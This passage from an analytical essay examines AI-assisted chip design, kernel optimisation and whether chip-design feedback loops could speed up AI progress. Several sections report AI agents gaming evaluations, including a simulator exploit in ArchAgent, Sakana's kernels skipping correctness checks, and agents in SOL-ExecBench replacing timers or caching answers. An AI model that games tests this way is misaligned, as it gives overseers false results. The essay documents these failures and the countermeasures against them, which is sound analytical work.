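A search that keeps the highest-scoring design tends to keep one whose performance the simulator overestimates. Suppose 5,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 3%. The top design would look about 11% better than the average. The real effect is probably smaller because similar designs have similar errors. This effect could easily account for a gain of a few per cent, but not for FAST's 2.4-fold gain.

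Some errors are worse than random ones because a search can exploit them. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a "simulator escape" in *ArchAgent*. One of ArchAgent's early cache-management rules made some writes bypass the cache. A real processor would have to send those writes to main memory, but the ChampSim simulator does not support such writes, so they vanished. The processor appeared faster because it had less work to do.

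ChampSim contained a check for this, but the compiler removes the check when it optimises the simulator for speed. No program produced a wrong answer either, because ChampSim replays a recorded list of memory accesses without calculating results. The false gains were 3% and 4%, more than four times the valid gains of 0.7% and 0.9% that ArchAgent later achieved in simulation on the same benchmarks.

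A simulator can also leave out important hardware constraints. *CHIA* (2026), which describes a framework for this type of research, points out that ChampSim gives no reliable feedback on power, area or the slowest path in the circuit. A rule might therefore perform very well in simulation but need a circuit that is too slow to be practical. Gupta and colleagues checked their final rules by hand for this reason.

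They recommend simulators that are closer to the actual hardware, including ones that run a design's RTL on FPGAs. *BOOMerang* (2026) describes agents that start from the RTL of an existing processor and change a faster simulator until it behaves similarly to that processor. This should work well for modest changes to the processor. A completely new architecture has no RTL to compare the simulator with until someone writes it.

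### Kernels measured on real chips

An agent can test software for an existing chip on the chip itself, so it doesn't need a simulator. Within minutes, it can run and time a new version of a kernel, which is a small program that carries out one heavy calculation, such as a matrix multiplication.

AlphaEvolve, which also edited a TPU circuit, found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. Novikov and colleagues report that this made a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel originally took about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also achieved a speedup of up to 32.5% on a GPU kernel for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. Automated experiments reduced the time needed for this kind of work from weeks to days.

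OpenAI reports larger gains on the Jalapeño chip. For selected parts of its GPT-OSS model, attention and the mixture-of-experts layers, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those its experts had written. Mixture-of-experts layers send each token through only a few of many small networks. OpenAI checked the kernels on the chip. The whole model speeds up by less. For example, if the improved parts originally took half of the running time, the model would run 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

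The experts' kernels may also have been easy to beat, because OpenAI's chips had been working for only a few months. *KernelShift* (2026) shows that agents' results depend heavily on which kernels they are compared with. On Arm processors, the best agents wrote kernels that ran 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast as those in three widely used code collections. Against six kernels that the vendor had tuned by hand, the best agent averaged 0.70 times the speed, although it was faster on two of them. Google's engineers report a better result on TPUs, where agents matched experts' hand-tuned kernels (Wang, Cai and colleagues, *MaxKernel*, 2026).

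Researchers can judge a kernel against the roofline, which does not depend on anyone's earlier code. In *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, 2026), agents wrote three kernels for a FuriosaAI accelerator. There is little example code for this chip, so the agents summarised its documentation, measured the hardware and recorded which programs its compiler accepted. After 12 days, their kernels were 9.3 times as fast as the official ones. That ratio mostly suggests that the official kernels were slow. More impressively, each new kernel took at most 1.25 times as long as the chip needs just to fetch the weights, so even a perfect kernel could save no more than a fifth of the time.

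### Fast kernels that skip the work

A test run on a real chip can still give wrong results if the test program has mistakes. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could write GPU kernels that run 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for AI models. Outside researchers could not reproduce the speedups. Sakana then admitted that its system had found a memory exploit in the test code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, as *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports.

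*Kevin* (2025), about a model trained to write such kernels, describes a flaw of this type in KernelBench, a popular set of tasks. The test program calculated the correct answer, then ran the new kernel, which could receive the same memory for its output with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result could therefore pass, and it would be very fast. Running the new kernel first fixed the problem.

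Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), is much more careful. Lange, Sun and colleagues found that flaws in KernelBench allowed false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some tasks contained steps that didn't affect the output, so a kernel could skip them. When they excluded the flawed tasks, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. They also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and times it in more than one way. On individual operations in that benchmark, their best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch.

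Better tests have not stopped agents from gaming benchmarks. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark, automatic checks rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of the agents' submissions. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other kernels replaced the timing function, ran work that the timer did not measure, or saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that agents beat an established library of GPU kernels, but only with explicit rules against such tricks and with people redirecting the agents when they got stuck.

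### A chip for AI to program

Most chips hide some of their complexity from programmers. A cache, for example, automatically selects which data to keep nearby, which is convenient but makes a program's speed hard to predict. OpenAI gave Jalapeño's programmers more direct control, partly because it expected many of them to be AI systems.

A program for Jalapeño specifies where each block of data is, when it moves between cores and when the cores wait for each other. A special network handles the most common exchanges between cores. People can easily understand this way of programming, but working out the best placement and timing for a large calculation by hand would be tedious. OpenAI leaves that to an AI system, which starts with a slow but correct kernel and keeps rearranging the work to make it faster.

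Predictable hardware should make such a search easier. If an agent moves a block of data closer to the cores that use it, the measured time should improve because of that move, not because of what a cache happened to contain. OpenAI says that its AI tools helped the team get three models that were not in its original plans running at high speed within two months. That is quick, but it is hard to tell how much the chip's design helped without the same agents' results on an ordinary GPU. Chun's agents did well within two weeks on a chip that nobody had chosen for being easy for AI to use, though they wrote only three kernels.

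### How far to specialise

A chip designed around one AI model can be very efficient, but the model may be out of date by the time the chip arrives. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI changes over months and hardware over years, so chip designers have to guess at workloads that do not exist yet. For most of the planned Jalapeño chips, designers had to guess about three years ahead.

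In FAST's results, a separate chip for each of the same five AI models averaged 2.8 times TPU v3's performance per watt, compared with 2.4 times for the shared chip. Designing for one model instead of five therefore improved performance per watt by only about 17%. If a single-model chip became worthless once its model went out of use, a company would have to be at least 86% sure that the model would stay in use before choosing such a chip.

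Zhang and colleagues also estimated that, to recover the design cost, a company would have to install 2,164 to 3,534 chips of each single-model design, or 2,792 of the shared design, which it could use for much more of its work. These estimates use 2021 prices and assume three years of service. The number would be higher for a single-model chip that went out of use sooner.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an extreme form of specialisation, building a model's weights into the chip's metal wiring so that the chip never has to fetch them. This would remove the limit on generation in the roofline example. Most of the masks would be the same for every chip, and only those for some upper wiring layers would depend on the weights. Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate that the first version of a system that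 runs GPT-OSS 120B would cost $184 million, and each update to the weights $44.3 million.

They estimate from circuit layouts, not a manufactured chip, that the system would have 5,555 times the throughput of an NVIDIA H100. That implies only 45 tokens per second from the H100, far below what a GPU can do when it serves many users at once. Their estimate of 8.6 times the throughput per dollar with yearly updates is more useful. Each update would still need new masks and months at the factory, and a model with a different structure would need a new design.

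A less drastic option is to leave some of the hardware's behaviour adjustable. In simulation, Gupta and colleagues tuned the settings of a cache rule separately for each program, which an owner could do on an installed chip without new masks. The gain was small. Programs ran 2.4% faster on average than with the best previous rule, and one ran 8.1% faster.

Engineers can also adapt a chip after manufacture by writing new kernels, as OpenAI did to make Jalapeño run three models it had not planned for. All three are mixture-of-experts language models that rely on attention, so they resemble the models the chip was built for. OpenAI's work therefore gives little evidence of how well the chip would run a model that works in a completely different way.

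## How far better chip design could speed up AI

AI models run on chips and now help to design them, so each could keep improving the other. The evidence so far suggests that better chip design will make AI progress somewhat faster but will not cause a sudden acceleration by itself. A new design takes years to reach data centres in volume, most measured gains are small, and the supply of factories and electricity limits how many chips can be made and run. This conclusion would change if AI also sped up its own software research or the building of factories.

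### The loop, link by link

Better AI designs better chips, or designs them faster. Better chips do more computing per dollar or per watt. Companies use the extra computing to train and run better AI, which then helps design the next chip.

Ricursive Intelligence, the company that AlphaChip's two lead authors founded, takes its name from this cycle. "The idea of a recursive self-improvement loop is what inspires us," co-founder Anna Goldie says in The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, her co-founder Azalia Mirhoseini argues that chips that deliver more computing for the same money would bring the next generation of AI sooner, because AI models improve fairly predictably with more computing, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. She adds that AI methods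 now change faster than anyone can design chips for them, so quicker chip design would also allow more co-design.

Ricursive proposes to cut chip design from years to weeks, Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design*. Investors valued the company at $4 billion when it had fewer than ten employees. Peddie also reports that critics say self-improving AI has so far worked only on narrow tasks.

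Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a wider cycle at the company in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*. Better chips and software make AI cheaper, cheaper AI attracts more customers, and their payments fund the next chips and models. She also expects greater efficiency to raise demand. This weakens the loop in one respect, because computing used to serve customers is not available for research, so part of each gain contributes to AI development only through revenue.

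OpenAI has completed part of one round of the cycle in which AI helps design chips that speed up AI. Shan and colleagues point out that models running on NVIDIA's GPUs helped design Jalapeño, a possible successor to those GPUs. Jalapeño is not yet in production, and OpenAI built it to run models rather than train them. It could still speed up research by running AI agents and by freeing other chips for training.

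### When the loop would accelerate

A loop can feed itself and still slow down. What matters is how much each round improves the chips and how long the round takes:

yearly growth factor = (gain per round)^(12 ÷ months per round)

Suppose one round makes chips 1.5 times as efficient and takes 24 months. Efficiency then grows by 22% a year. If the next round brings the same gain in 18 months, growth rises to 31%. If it takes 18 months but the gain is only 1.3 times, growth falls to 19%. Growth is sure to keep its pace if each round brings at least as large a proportional gain as the last and takes no longer. It can speed up only if the gains get larger or the rounds get shorter.

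*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities of its links, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by 1%. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity is 0.5 from AI ability to chip-design progress, 0.4 from design progress to available computing, and 0.5 from computing to AI progress. Making AI 10% better would then produce about 5% more design progress, 2% more computing and 1% more AI progress.

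The strengths of separate loops add up, however. Growth sustains its own acceleration when the total exceeds 1, meaning that a 1% improvement in technology raises the pace of new improvements by more than 1%. A chip loop that could never accelerate alone might still help push a software loop past that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would not yet accelerate without growth in computing or human labour. For that to happen, AI research would have to become at least 15% more productive for every point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. The 9% figure is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

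Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen once AI can do all AI research. In their analysis, progress accelerates when *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1, because the growing supply of AI labour then outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Historical estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The lower estimate from Cunningham and colleagues is compatible with this, because it describes research that AI has only partly automated.

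Chips matter to this argument because researchers need computing to test new ideas, and they may need more of it as the largest models grow. If the need grows in proportion to the models, the limited data suggest that software research alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. How much chip design matters depends largely on whether such small tests are enough. If they are, software can improve rapidly on existing chips; otherwise, the supply of computing limits the pace of progress.

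Several fields can also accelerate together. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model sectors whose research makes the others more productive. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, so the model must stop being accurate by then. This suggests that a little automation outside software could matter a great deal, but the result depends on fully automating software research.

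### Three loops with different delays

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought distinguished three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, whose delays differ greatly. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, it improves chips and the processes for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories to produce more chips.

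| Loop | What a new round has to wait for | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs | Seconds for small changes to an agent's tools; three months or more for a large training run |
| Chip technology | Design, fabrication and installation | Two to three years for a new chip; decades for a new kind of lithography |
| Chip production | New factories, equipment and power supplies | Years |

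Forethought argued that each loop could accelerate by itself. It estimated that together they could raise effective computing, a measure that counts better software as extra computing, by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. The estimate does not cover how quickly this would happen. Forethought expected the hardware loops to start more gradually than the software one.

Chan and colleagues concentrate on software for the same reason. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The software loop is also already partly running. They cite Anthropic figures on the share of its research and development work that AI finished by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

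### How much computing a better design adds

OpenAI reduced the size of Jalapeño's matrix engine by 10%. If the engine originally filled 30% of the die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuit), the reduction freed 3% of the die. Filling that space with more of the same circuits would give each die about 3% more computing power.

A 3% gain is very small as one step in a feedback loop. A company would need about 23 such gains in a row to double its computing power, and each would probably be harder to find than the last.

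Whole chip generations improve much faster than that. Using NVIDIA's launch claims, Shan and colleagues estimate that its Rubin systems do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the earlier GB200 systems. NVIDIA also uses AI in its design work, but smaller arithmetic circuits cannot explain a gain of that size. Most of it must come from changes such as faster memory, new manufacturing processes, different number formats and better software.

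Energy use supports the same conclusion. According to Chen and colleagues, moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. If arithmetic used 40% of a chip's energy, making arithmetic use 10% less would save only 4% of the total.

The simulated gains from co-design suggest that AI could achieve more by improving the architecture. Chen and colleagues, who include Mirhoseini and OpenAI's Richard Ho, set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. Their plan uses AI throughout the design process, but also depends on stacking memory and computing circuits in dense layers and on AI models that need less computation. Factories still have to learn to make stacked chips reliably, even though a design agent can propose one in an afternoon.

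### How much time faster design saves

OpenAI spent about nine months designing Jalapeño and expects most of the output in late 2027, about 34 months after the design work began. The other 25 months are for making samples, testing them, revising the chip and increasing production. The table shows how changing only the design phase would affect the total.

| Design phase | Months from design start to volume | Compared with Jalapeño's 34 months |
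|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 49 | Jalapeño is 31% quicker |
| 18 months | 43 | Jalapeño is 21% quicker |
| 9 months | 34 | – |
| Instant | 25 | 26% quicker than Jalapeño |

Halving the design phase from 18 months to nine therefore shortens the whole project by about a fifth. But the usual design time of 18 to 24 months is counted from the concept, and Jalapeño took about 12 months from that point, so a like-for-like comparison gives a saving of 14% to 24% of the whole project. AI accounts for only part of that saving, and how much is unknown.

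The 25 months can also vary. NVIDIA began shipping Rubin systems about ten months after tape-out, although first shipments come well before full volume. At that pace, cutting design from 18 months to nine would reduce the time to first shipment from 28 months to 19, or by 32%. Faster design saves a larger percentage of the total time when the later stages are shorter.

Most of the potential saving in the design phase is in writing and checking hardware code. Experts cited in Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry, say these two tasks can take 12 to 14 months of a two-year design. Halving that time would save six or seven months, or 12% to 14% of the 49-month project in the table. According to the same analysis, agents learn slowly from physical design, because a circuit that looks better after synthesis is often no better after place and route, and finding out can take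 days.

Wang reaches similar figures with a hypothetical project that runs from specification to a tested chip. In the middle scenario, AI makes specification and coding four times as fast and verification twice as fast, but fabrication and assembly only 3% faster, which shortens the project by 32%. The cautious scenario shortens it by 14% and the optimistic one by 50%. Fabrication, assembly and the testing of samples make up 30% of the original schedule, so even instant design and verification could make the project at most 3.3 times as fast.

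Wang thinks avoiding a failed chip may matter more than speeding up any single stage. If an extra stepping delays volume production by six months, and better verification cuts the chance of needing one from 80% to 40%, the expected saving is 2.4 months, more than a quarter of the time it took to design Jalapeño. Better verification can therefore bring a working chip sooner even if the verification itself takes longer.

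The time after tape-out also rules out the most extreme form of the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The faster computers let them achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

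Ord proves that growth can become infinite within a finite period only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Chips do not meet that condition. If Jalapeño's nine-month design phase halved with each new round while the other 25 months stayed the same, the first four rounds would take 34, 29.5, 27.3 and 26.1 months. That adds up to almost ten years, enough time for about three and a half rounds at the original speed. Ord considers it plausible that growth in a loop with a minimum round length would rise to a faster but steady rate, and later level off as possible improvements ran out.

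### Overlapping generations and new software

These calculations cover one chip at a time, but large chip companies work on several generations at once. Friar says OpenAI already has future generations of its chip under way. If a company starts a new design every 12 months, a new chip reaches volume production every 12 months, even though each takes 34 months. If every chip is 1.4 times as efficient as the one before, efficiency grows by 40% a year, however long each chip takes. Faster design then helps mainly by letting the same engineers start more projects and wait longer before they commit to an architecture.

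Overlapping chip projects doesn't shorten the wait before AI running on one chip can help design another, though. Suppose a company starts designs now, in 12 months and in 24 months. The first chip reaches volume production in month 34, too late for AI running on it to shape the start of the other two designs. That AI can contribute fully only to the design that starts in month 36.

A stronger reply to the delay is that the AI doing the design work keeps improving even while it runs on existing chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Chip designers can use each better model as soon as it appears, so rapid software progress could keep speeding up the slower hardware cycle. This is the best reason to expect chip progress to accelerate,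 and it does not depend on AI-designed chips first improving the AI that helps design them.

New kernels can also speed up chips that are already installed, with no need to manufacture anything. Besides the gains over experts' code, Shan and colleagues saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks as OpenAI improved the software. In a feedback loop, a gain that takes two weeks can matter more than a larger one that takes three years. But kernels cannot make a chip exceed its peak arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, and the easiest gains come while the software is new. Performance on each new chip therefore improves quickly at first, and further progress then depends on better models or the next chip.

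### Factories, power and checking

A better design makes each chip more useful, but the number of chips depends on factories. AI and faster computing have already helped with some factory work. Wang cites a report from NVIDIA, TSMC and Synopsys that they sped up certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times, and an industry analysis that links AI to 3% to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. These gains don't necessarily get chips to customers sooner, because wafers that pass through one machine faster may then have to wait for the next.

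Testing may offer larger savings. In a study of chips made by NXP, researchers proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the test items for some devices. Wang cautions that this would not necessarily cut testing time by the same percentage, because some tests take much longer than others, and that a shorter test programme may let more faulty chips reach customers.

Electricity is the tighter limit for some companies. Shan and colleagues write that data-centre power limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does. A Jalapeño system has 128 accelerators and needs about 160 kilowatts, including its host computers. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, which could run 625 of these systems, or 80,000 accelerators, if none of the power went to cooling or other uses. Another 80,000 accelerators would need another 100 megawatts, and connecting a data centre to the grid often takes longer than building it.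 Some operators have installed gas turbines on site to avoid the wait.

Better chip designs are more valuable when a site's power is limited, because efficiency is the only way to get more work from that site. On a 100-megawatt site, the 25% gain in work per watt that Shan and colleagues expect from Jalapeño's revised version would be equivalent to adding 25 megawatts without a new grid connection. But the benefit arrives slowly because companies replace their chips gradually. If new chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt and a company moves a fifth of its power supply to them each year, its total computing grows by only 10% in the first year.

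Verification can delay the loop even before a chip reaches the factory. Wang points out that agents can produce designs faster than engineers and tools can check them. Suppose agents produce 100 candidates a day, each check takes three hours, and the company has ten software licences in use day and night. The licences allow 80 checks a day, so the queue grows by 20 designs every day, and faster agents would make it grow more quickly. To keep up, the company would need quicker early checks, more licences, or agents that submit fewer, better candidates.

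People who expect an explosion reply that AI will remove these limits as well. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. They may be right, and AI agents have already taken over design tasks that seemed out of reach a few years ago. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Construction, chemical processing and grid connections seem likely to, because they involve physical work, permits and materials as well as decisions.

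### More designs, better designs and more chips

Ricursive's founders want many more companies to have their own chips. Goldie expects future companies to succeed without a chip-design team, just as NVIDIA and others became very valuable without owning factories. She calls this model "designless". Cost is the main obstacle today. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the average cost of designing a 3-nanometre chip at $600 million to $650 million and attributes 50% to 70% of design costs to human labour. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, so it may not be impartial, but the cost is clearly high enough to exclude most companies.

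If a custom chip costs $625 million to design and saves its owner $5,000 per unit compared with buying a standard one, the owner needs 125,000 units to break even. If AI removed $300 million of the labour cost, the owner would need only 65,000. That could bring custom chips to products such as hearing aids and augmented-reality glasses, both of which Goldie mentions. Forecasts of the most advanced AI would change much less, because the companies that build it can already afford custom chips. More designs also wouldn't increase factory capacity, and could leave more customers competing for it.

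Better designs affect those forecasts more directly. Suppose software makes AI 2.5 times as efficient each year, chips become 1.4 times as efficient, and the power supply stays the same. Effective computing then grows 3.5-fold a year. If AI-assisted design raised the yearly chip gain from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold, which would be a large improvement, effective computing would grow 4-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take 5.0 years instead of 5.5. On these assumptions, better chip design would bring the forecast dates forward by only months. The effect would be larger if software research needed ever more computing for its experiments, because slow hardware would hold back the software gains too.

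Making more chips could have the largest effect, since a company with ten times as many chips and enough power can do ten times as much computing without any better design. It is also the slowest route and the easiest to see coming, because factories, power stations and orders for chipmaking equipment are visible years before the computing arrives. Anyone forecasting that hardware will make AI progress several times faster therefore has to explain how AI would speed up construction and energy supply, because faster chip design cannot produce that result alone.
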